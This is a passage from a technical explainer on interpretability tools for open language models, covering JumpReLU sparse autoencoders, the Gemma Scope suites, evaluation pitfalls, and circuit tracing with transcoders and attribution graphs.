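The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, or L0, is the number of nonzero latents. Each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, however large its value. Raising $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions that are easier to read but less accurate, because they leave more out.

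Earlier SAEs used a different penalty, L1, which adds up the sizes of the active latents. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking every value a little, which tends to make the reconstructions too weak. OpenAI's TopK method avoids this by keeping only the $K$ highest scores instead of using a penalty, but it normally gives every token the same number of latents, while JumpReLU lets the number vary.

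The count of active latents makes training awkward because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same, so its derivative is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. The training code therefore estimates the derivative from how many scores fall in a narrow band around the threshold, since a small move would switch those latents on or off. Too wide a band biases the estimate, while too narrow a band makes it so noisy that the thresholds don't train. Lieberum and colleagues tried several widths and settled on 0.001, after rescaling the activations so that one setting would suit every layer.

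A person or another language model names a latent only after this procedure, by looking at the texts that activate it.

### An example with three latents

In a small example, an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so each latent's score is the dot product of the input and the latent's direction. The offsets are zero and all three thresholds are 4.5.

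| Input | Scores | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | third | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5, 0, 3 | first | (5, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | none | (0, 0) | 9 |

For the input (3, 4), the third score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, the only one above 4.5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly the input. The input (5, 0) activates only the first latent and is also reconstructed exactly. The input (3, 0) points in the same direction as (5, 0), but it is too small to reach any threshold, so the decoder returns (0, 0).

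Lowering the thresholds to 2.5 would reconstruct (3, 0) correctly but not (3, 4). All three latents would be active on (3, 4), and their sum would be (3, 0) + (0, 4) + (3, 4) = (6, 8), twice the right answer. No threshold for the first latent can work for both inputs, because its score is 3 on each, but a better encoder can fix the problem. If the first latent's row in the encoder changes from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75), its score on (3, 4) drops to 0, while its scores on (5, 0) and (3, 0) stay at 5 and 3. Lowering only that latent's threshold to 2.5 then reconstructs all three inputs exactly. Gemma Scope's training allows this kind of correction because the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder and the two then change independently.

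Now suppose the first direction stands for French and the second for legal language, so that (3, 4) is a French contract. The SAE can describe it accurately with the first two latents, in amounts 3 and 4, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or with the third latent alone, with a penalty of $\lambda$. The penalty favours the second description, which leaves the "French" latent inactive on a French document. A researcher who relies on that latent to find French text will miss every French contract. This fault, in which a specific latent takes over part of what a general one should cover, is called feature absorption. Lieberum and colleagues had a related worry about their widest dictionaries. They thought it plausible that the penalty makes a wide SAE use its extra latents for frequent combinations of concepts that it already has.

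### The first suite and what it cost

The first Gemma Scope covers three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. Each site has SAEs of two sizes, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B has 42, so this makes 26 × 3 × 2 + 42 × 3 × 2 = 408 SAEs, most of the "more than 400" in the main release. The rest are extra sizes at a few layers, up to about a million latents, and SAEs for three layers of the 27B model and three layers of the chat version of the 9B. Lieberum and colleagues also trained each SAE at several levels of sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000 if these are counted separately. The main release has more than 30 million latents, though many of them probably overlap.

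Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of different sizes at a single layer so that researchers can study the dictionaries themselves. A latent in a small dictionary often seems to split into several specialised ones in a larger dictionary, and nobody has established which size is right. There may be no single right size. Someone looking for deception might need only one broad latent, while someone studying a particular kind of lie would want it split.

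Computing was only one part of the cost. The stored activations came to about 20 pebibytes, and the arithmetic for one site in the 9B model shows why. Most SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens. Each token gives 3,584 numbers, and each number takes 4 bytes at 32-bit precision:

$$8\times10^{9} \times 3584 \times 4 \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes} \approx 104\ \text{TiB}$$

Lieberum and colleagues round this to 100 TiB. The 9B model has 126 such sites, for a total of roughly 13 PiB, and the 2B model brings this to about 17 PiB. Longer training runs, the 27B model and a generous reserve make up the rest.

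The team stored the activations for reuse because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same site, and often to train them again with other settings. An SAE is a very shallow network, so most of the compute goes into running Gemma to produce the activations. By the team's calculation, storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. The disks also have to be fast, because training a single SAE on the 9B model without delays requires reading more than 1 GiB per second.

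Using the finished SAEs takes fewer computing resources than training them. An SAE with 131,000 latents for the 9B model has two matrices of 131,072 × 3,584 numbers, or about 940 million weights. Lieberum and colleagues found that halving the precision to 16 bits has a negligible effect on the results. At 16 bits, the file is about 1.9 GB.

### What Gemma Scope 2 adds

Gemma Scope 2 covers the pretrained and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3. The first suite included the 27B model and the chat models only as extras. In the new suite, every layer of all ten models has SAEs at the same three sites, as well as transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer.

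| Component | Layers | Models | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and transcoders | every layer | all | 16k and 262k |
| SAEs and transcoders, wider choice of settings | four layers, separately | all | 16k to 262k, and 1M for the residual stream |
| Crosscoders | the same four layers, jointly | all | 65k to 1M |
| Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) | every layer, jointly | 270M and 1B only | 262k and 524k |

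McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs by taking each SAE for a pretrained model and training it further on conversations. The user prompts came from two public datasets, and the Gemma chat models wrote the replies. Earlier work had suggested that this step preserves most latents, so a researcher can compare the two SAEs to look for what chat training changed.

The training also differs from that of the first suite in several ways. In the earlier loss, nobody could choose the number of active latents directly. The team had to pick a $\lambda$ and see what number came out. The new sparsity penalty contains a target $L_0^{\star}$:

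$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\star}}\,\bigl(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^{\star}\bigr)^2$$

With a target of 50, the penalty is zero for an activation that uses exactly 50 latents, $4\lambda$ for one that uses 60, and $100\lambda$ for one that uses 100. Using too few latents also adds a penalty, so training settles near the target from either side.

A second penalty deals with latents that are active too often. The first suite had a cluster of latents that were active on a large share of all tokens, which makes them hard to connect with any particular concept. An aggressive version of the new penalty removes every latent that is active more than 10% of the time, but this may not be purely beneficial. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that some of the dense latents in the first Gemma Scope come in opposing pairs, aligned with the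 direction in which the model's activations vary most. Those latents reflected something real in the model, though not something a person would call a concept.

Matryoshka training, after the Russian nesting dolls, is meant to reduce feature absorption. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to give a decent reconstruction on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, the error term becomes a sum over several values of $m$:

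$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

To see the effect on the French contract from the example, let $m$ take the values 2 and 3. With thresholds of 4.5, the first two latents are both inactive on the contract, (3, 4), so $\hat{x}_{1:2}$ is (0, 0) and the loss goes up by 25. Training can remove that error by lowering the first threshold below 3 and the second below 4. The "French" and "legal" latents are then active on the contract and reconstruct it exactly. The third latent would now only add a surplus, so training will tend to push it towards something the first two can't express. The lower thresholds also mean that the SAE no longer loses (3, 0).

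Real dictionaries follow this pattern only loosely. In Gemma Scope 2, latents early in the order are generally active considerably more often than later ones, as expected if they represent more general concepts. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites earlier evidence that the method reduces absorption. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether it also helps with the splitting of latents in larger dictionaries.

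The team trained a few SAEs for a short final stage with an extra loss term, which measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. This should favour latents that affect the model's output over those that only account for a lot of variance.

The crosscoders reduce duplication between layers. A concept that appears at layer 16 of the 27B model will often still be in the residual stream at layer 40, and separate SAEs would each use a latent for it. A crosscoder trains on four layers at once, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, and can represent the concept with one latent. Each latent reads from one of the four layers and writes only to that layer and later ones, so the crosscoder can't use information from later layers to reconstruct earlier ones. To save compute, the team built each crosscoder from already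 trained single-layer SAEs, leaving out latents that closely resembled one already taken from an earlier layer.

CLTs, which are used to trace computations across the whole model, exist only for the two smallest sizes, probably because of the compute that larger ones would require. A CLT needs a separate decoder for each pair of a layer it reads from and a layer it writes to, so the number of decoders grows roughly with the square of the model's depth. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and needs 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 decoders. The 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953, each much larger.

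Even without those, the project was far larger than the first suite. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and trained over 1 trillion parameters in total. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab so far.

For most purposes, McDougall and colleagues recommend a residual-stream SAE from one of the four selected layers, with 65k or 262k latents and the "medium" setting of 30 to 60 active latents per token.

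### How good are the dictionaries?

One test replaces the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. The increase in the model's cross-entropy is called delta loss. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A delta loss of 0.1 therefore means these probabilities fell by about 10% on average.

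The other common measure looks only at the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the mean activation. FVU and delta loss can give different results. In both suites, FVU is about the same at all three sites, but delta loss is clearly higher for the residual stream because every later layer depends on it.

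Lieberum and colleagues found that the first suite does best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspect this is because the SAEs trained on mostly English text, so the SAEs will probably be less accurate for studying how a jailbreak works in Finnish, for example. The reconstruction error is also close to zero for the first few tokens of a text and then rises quickly, so an SAE will look better on short test prompts than on long documents. More encouragingly, when the team inserted SAEs trained on the pretrained 9B model into its chat version, the loss on the chat model's replies rose only slightly more than it did with SAEs made for that version.

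Whether the latents mean anything to a person has to be tested separately. For the first suite, the evidence comes from human raters, who judged the latents of JumpReLU SAEs about as interpretable as those of two rival designs. McDougall and colleagues automated the test. They show a language model some texts that activate a latent and some that don't, and the model writes an explanation of the difference. The model then uses that explanation to work out which texts in a new, shuffled set activate the latent, which is easy if the explanation is good. Latents that are active less often scored somewhat better, which supports the decision to penalise frequent ones. Making the dictionary larger or letting more latents be active at once improved the reconstruction but had little effect on these scores.

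A high score shows only that someone can predict when the latent is active. A latent could score well while missing half the cases of the concept in its label, like the "French" latent that ignores contracts. Both Gemma Scope papers warn that there is no consensus on how to reliably measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. Work by outside researchers in 2026 adds support to that warning.

Delisle and Tan, at the University of Chicago, found a problem with FVU. In many models a few activations are enormous, and they stretch the data along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction almost perfectly and get credit for most of the variance, while it does much worse on everything else. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE makes almost no error along it, then the error on the rest, which they call content, is

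$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

They measured both figures for 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. For the 12 from Gemma Scope 2, all of them for the 1B model, the content error was typically 2.1 times the total. That would put about half of the variance along the one direction. A few of their measurements, for SAEs of similar size where possible, look like this:

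| SAE | Active latents per token | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2B model, layer 12 | 74 | 17.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemma Scope, 9B model, layer 21 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Gemma Scope 2, 1B model, layer 7 | 57 | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemma Scope 2, 1B model, layer 13 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Llama Scope, 8B model, layer 16 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |

At layer 12 or 13, halfway through the network, Gemma Scope 2 seems to have about a third less overall error than its predecessor, but slightly more once one direction in the activations is excluded. The lower overall error is therefore not evidence of progress, though the comparison doesn't prove that the newer training method is no better, because the two SAEs belong to different models. A researcher who uses the layer-13 dictionary should assume that it misses about a quarter of what the activation contains apart from that direction,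 and the missing part may include some of what a safety researcher is looking for.

Other measures are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined 34 scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE several times each, with different random starting points, and then split the variation in each score by its source. For two of the standard scores, which test how cleanly latents separate one concept from another, differences between variants accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Most of the rest came from the random starting point and from when in training the score was measured. Picking the best variant on those scores after training only one SAE of each kind is therefore largely a matter of luck.

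An SAE's dictionary also depends on the random starting point of its training. Delisle and Tan cite a study of an 8-billion-weight Llama in which two SAEs, trained on the same data from different starting points, shared only about 30% of their latents. This makes it hard to argue that either dictionary lists the model's true concepts. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat runs with different random starts for one combination of settings at the selected layers, so users can check whether a latent turns up again.

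### Suites for other models

Several other groups have released comparable suites. The closest in scope is from Alibaba's Qwen team. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including two mixtures of experts. The SAEs cover every layer, but only the residual stream, and six of the seven models are pretrained models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, at all three sites. It also compares the suites' training data. Google DeepMind and Alibaba used private text, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly, while the new Qwen3 SAEs and Llama Scope, a 2024 suite for Llama 3.1 8B, used public datasets. OpenAI has released SAEs for GPT-2, a 2019 model, but none of these suites covers its gpt-oss models.

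Qwen-Scope's SAEs can perform badly on text that includes extremely large activations, which the Qwen team left out of the training data. Most of these activations came from the first token of a text. When Delisle and Tan ran the SAEs for Qwen3-8B on ordinary text without the same filter, the content error at layer 18 was about 20 times that of guessing the average. After they removed the 0.8% of activations with the largest values, the error fell to about a third of the content variance, similar to Llama Scope's.

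Google DeepMind does not appear to have made a Gemma Scope for Gemma 4. In August 2026 Google's documentation listed only the suite by Lieberum and colleagues for Gemma 2 and its successor for Gemma 3. Outsiders have started to train their own SAEs for Gemma 4. The hackathon project *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), which studies how models refuse dangerous biology questions, could use Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 but had to train an SAE for the smallest Gemma 4. In June 2026 Neuronpedia added Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, with a Matryoshka dictionary of 131k latents for one of the 31B model's 60 layers, layer 30. Researchers who need every layer still have to work with Gemma 3, which lacks Gemma 4's thinking mode, or switch to another developer's models, such as Qwen3.5.

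## How does circuit tracing work on an open model?

When Gemma 2 2B processes the text "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", an SAE can show that a latent for Texas is active, although the text never mentions Texas. The SAE can't show whether the model used this latent to reach its answer, Austin. The model might simply associate Dallas with Austin, in which case the Texas latent would be active without contributing to the answer.

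Circuit tracing is a way to tell these cases apart. It produces an attribution graph, a map of which latents influenced other latents and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on Anthropic's own models and described it in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. Two months later, Anthropic released tools for applying it to open models.

SAEs are awkward for this purpose because of the MLPs. Suppose a researcher has one SAE for the activations that enter an MLP and another for those that leave it, and wants to know how much a "Dallas" latent in the first contributed to a "Texas" latent in the second. The MLP has thousands of nonlinear neurons, so each latent's contribution depends on which others are active. The researcher could switch off latents one at a time, but *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes one run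 of the model per active latent, which is a lot of compute even for small models. Estimates from derivatives are faster but less accurate.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, where an SAE would rebuild the input. If $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP and $y$ the vector that comes out, then

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

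and training makes $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ small while keeping few latents active. The transcoder can then stand in for the MLP. Each active latent adds its own direction to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation, and a researcher can follow that direction to later layers.

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to spend latents on it. A skip transcoder covers that part with one extra matrix:

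$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{skip}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$$

Both kinds work on one layer at a time, so they duplicate latents between layers just as separate SAEs do. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces this by training on all layers together. Its latents read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the input at layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell}$ for the latents there,

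$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each latent $i$ of

$$\lambda \tanh(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert\, a_i)$$

where $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ collects everything the latent writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent costs about $\lambda$ however strong it is. The effect is similar to counting the active latents, as Gemma Scope's penalty does.

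CLTs are very large because the number of decoders grows with the square of the model's depth, as it did for Gemma Scope 2. Hanna and colleagues trained one with 2.5 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, where a latent can write to 13.5 layers on average. Each latent has 2,304 weights for the layer it reads from and another 2,304 for each layer it writes to, so the CLT has more than 80 billion weights, about thirty times as many as the model.

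The training time is more manageable. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a CLT of 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one of 5 million latents on the 9B model. A university could afford the smaller run. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues skipped the calculations for inactive latents, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They still had to split the decoders over many processors.

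### Building an attribution graph

The obvious way to use a CLT is to swap it in for all the MLPs and study the resulting model. This works only moderately well, because small errors in early layers accumulate. Anthropic's largest CLT for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones.)

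They therefore correct the swapped model separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the CLT's error at every layer and token, the attention patterns (how strongly each token attends to each earlier one), and the denominators that the model uses to rescale its vectors. In the swapped model, they add the errors back as constants and hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed at their recorded values. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models arrive at the output in the same way.

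With all this fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds, and the influence of one latent on another is a simple product. Let the source latent $s$ have activation $a_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$, and let $e_t$ be the encoder direction of the target latent $t$. Then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\; e_t$$

The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ carries the vector from the source's layer and token to the target's. It sums all paths through the residual stream, which passes the vector on unchanged, and through attention heads, each of which multiplies it by the attention weight and a fixed matrix. A CLT latent writes to several layers, so it has one such term for each layer it writes to before the target. Apart from constant offsets, these influences sum to the score that the target's encoder computes before the threshold is applied.

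For example, take a latent at the token "Dallas" with activation 3 and decoder direction (1, 0). The last token attends to "Dallas" with weight 0.4 through one head, whose matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). The target latent at the last token has encoder direction (0.5, 2). The influence is 3 × 0.4 × (0 × 0.5 + 1 × 2) = 2.4. If everything else contributes 0.6, the total score is 3. This is above the target's threshold of 2.5, so the target is active at 3. Without the "Dallas" latent, its score would be 0.6 and it would be inactive. The influences add up exactly to the score, but the effect of removing one isn't necessarily proportional to its size. Removing a source that contributes 0.6 would also switch the target off, because the score would fall to 2.4.

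The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The software takes the absolute value of every influence and scales the values so that those entering each node sum to 1. It multiplies the values along each path to get the path's strength, and adds up all paths between two nodes. If the matrix $P$ holds the scaled values, the totals are

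$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 connections.

People do most of the rest by hand. They label each remaining latent and group those that play the same part on this prompt. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model is completing an acronym, and three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They play the same part here because all that matters is that the word starts with D. Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual processes". Two people could reasonably group the latents in the same graph differently.

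The last step is to test the proposed explanation on the original model. The researcher changes a group of latents, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, and checks whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues also tested many pairs of latents and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the first latent's influence on the second in the graph and the effect of switching the first one off. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. In their case studies, they usually changed whole groups of latents and picked the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes it easier for an explanation to pass the test.

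### From Dallas to Austin

Hanna and colleagues used the Dallas question as a worked example for Gemma 2 2B. They describe tracing it with their 2.5-million-latent CLT, but the annotated graph they link to appears on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* under Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. It contains these groups:

| Label | Active at the token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
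| state | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18, 19 |

The graph suggests that the model takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To test this, Hanna and colleagues traced the same question about Oakland and found a group of latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas question, multiplied the Texas latents by −4, and set the California latents to 10 times their original value. The published probabilities are for a slightly different wording, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The probability of Austin fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and the model gave Sacramento 30.3% after the change.

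*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports two simpler tests. Suppressing the "capital" group makes the model answer "Texas", as expected if it has found the state but no longer looks up the capital. Suppressing "Texas" makes it answer "Albany", which is still a state capital, but New York's instead of Texas's.

These results are good evidence that Gemma 2 2B can use the state to find the capital. They don't show how much of the original 44.1% came from this route, since multipliers of −4 and 10 push the latents far beyond their usual values. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published a joint post, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues). It reports that the graph for this question also contains shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin,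 so both of the possibilities at the start of this section are partly right.

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They give addition as an example of why this matters. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show no helix, only separate latents for particular combinations of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing the MLP's output with few latents, but not for preserving the geometry of the model's representations.

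A partial remedy is to calculate the connections between latents from the weights alone, without any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found that many of the strongest connections join latents that are never active together, so those connections have no effect in practice. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together removes many of these, but it also hides cases where one latent consistently keeps another inactive.

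### The circuit-tracer library

According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the circuit-tracer library as Anthropic Fellows, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentors. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web interface. Earlier open software could find circuits in models of up to about 2 billion weights, and usually needed a whole dataset of examples. circuit-tracer needs a single prompt and has handled models of up to 14 billion weights. It can handle larger models partly because it keeps the decoders on disk and loads only what it needs. Tracing Gemma 2 2B takes about 15 GB of graphics memory, which is available in the free version of Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser.

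People who don't want to write code can use Neuronpedia. They type in a prompt, get a graph a few seconds later, and can group latents and share the result as a link. Lin counted almost 5,000 graphs two weeks after the release (*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025). By August 2025, users could also change latents from the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues put the total at over 7,000.

Neuronpedia also uses language models to label latents, with uneven results. For example, latent 5943 in layer 21 belongs to the "say a capital city" group. The older labelling method described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. Lin's newer method, which also uses the output tokens that a latent makes more likely, labelled it "cities".

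The site also displays Anthropic's own graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can click through them and disagree with the labels, but they can't trace a new prompt or change a latent.

The first release supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the list has grown since:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | no |
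| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes, from Gemma Scope 2 | 270M and 1B only |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | yes, from researchers at Meta | no |

Another developer maintains a copy of the library, and its *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI also lists a CLT for gpt-oss-20b. If this CLT works well, people could use it to trace circuits in one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

According to the release notes for Decode Research's *circuit-tracer*, users have been able since February 2026 to trace back from any direction in the model's final vector, not only from an output token. They can use this to find, for instance, what pushed the model towards one answer over another. The notes also describe a bug that lasted until January 2026, in which the software left out the extra matrix when it calculated the errors of skip transcoders. This made the error nodes too large in graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3, and older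 graphs need to be generated again to correct them.

### What other groups could reproduce

By August 2025, the Anthropic Fellows, EleutherAI and Goodfire had each built their own version of the method. Lindsey and colleagues report that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing and nobody could interpret some others. The behaviours were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the models were much smaller.

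In one of the new results, Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller found latents in Llama 3.2 1B that track where a clause ends. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or with "was discarded", and changing these latents changes which kind of continuation the model writes.

A stricter test is to try the method on a mechanism that researchers already know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied CLTs to GPT-2 on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. An earlier study had worked out how the model does this. The CLT found sensible latents without any tuning, including one that is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11 and that favours larger numbers. It also found one that favours even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with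 the task. The results differed somewhat from the earlier study, mainly because many latents covered only a narrow range of years. Lindsey and colleagues think training for sparsity probably causes this. If so, a researcher who didn't already know the mechanism could mistake a general rule for a collection of special cases.

The joint post also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2, using 260 prompts. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even when both had about the same number of weights, though the gap was not dramatic. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For one prompt on Anthropic's 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

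McDougall and colleagues made their own comparison on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, with the single prompt "The National Data Authority (N". The CLT again needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the influence, and skip connections helped both types, but one prompt can't settle much. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections reduced the reconstruction error but mostly lowered the replacement score. They suspect that the extra matrix passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections were a net benefit, so their value seems to depend on the model.

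Shorter graphs are easier to read but may be less faithful to the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders give a path of seven consecutive latents that all represent Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges into latents at layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two concepts strengthen each other through the following layers. The CLT's graph shows none of this interaction. If the model does work the way the per-layer graph shows, the CLT's simpler graph is wrong. Researchers studying models with more than a few billion weights mostly have to use per-layer transcoders, because hardly anyone has trained CLTs for models that large.

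### Errors, inactive latents and attention

An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. This is a particular problem for safety research, because transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, and jailbreaks often use deliberately strange text. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't determine what had triggered the refusal.

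Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, but even Anthropic's CLT of 30 million latents for Haiku had a 21.7% reconstruction error. Training dictionaries to match the model's final output doesn't seem to be an easy fix. When Lindsey and colleagues briefly trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders this way, the swapped model's predictions came closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

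Graphs also leave out inactive latents, which are sometimes the ones that matter. Anthropic found that Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default, and that latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone it doesn't know, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but a standard graph doesn't include them. Anthropic's researchers found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". This works if the researcher already suspects what is missing.

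The most serious gap in the original method is that it doesn't explain attention. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt, but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that recognition affected the answer by directing attention to option B. They found the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this.

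Anthropic extended the method to attention later in 2025, but in August Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced the extension on open models. A group called OpenMOSS has since developed its own version, described by Lin and colleagues, which replaces both the MLPs and the attention layers with sparse components. The attention components are called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). For each Lorsa component, the graph lists the latents that made one token attend to another, singly and in pairs. The pairs are necessary because attention depends on a match between the two tokens, but they make the calculation large because a thousand latents on each side make a million possible pairs.

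Neuronpedia added these graphs in April 2026, including one for the Dallas question, but only for Qwen3-1.7B. The method needs Lorsa components trained for each model, so researchers working on Gemma or gpt-oss can't use it until someone trains components for those models.

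## How do the newer tools turn a model's activations into words?

The latents in an SAE or an attribution graph need labels before anyone can read them, but two of Anthropic's 2026 releases produce words directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in four or five short passages, while the Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists only single words.

### Training a model to describe activations

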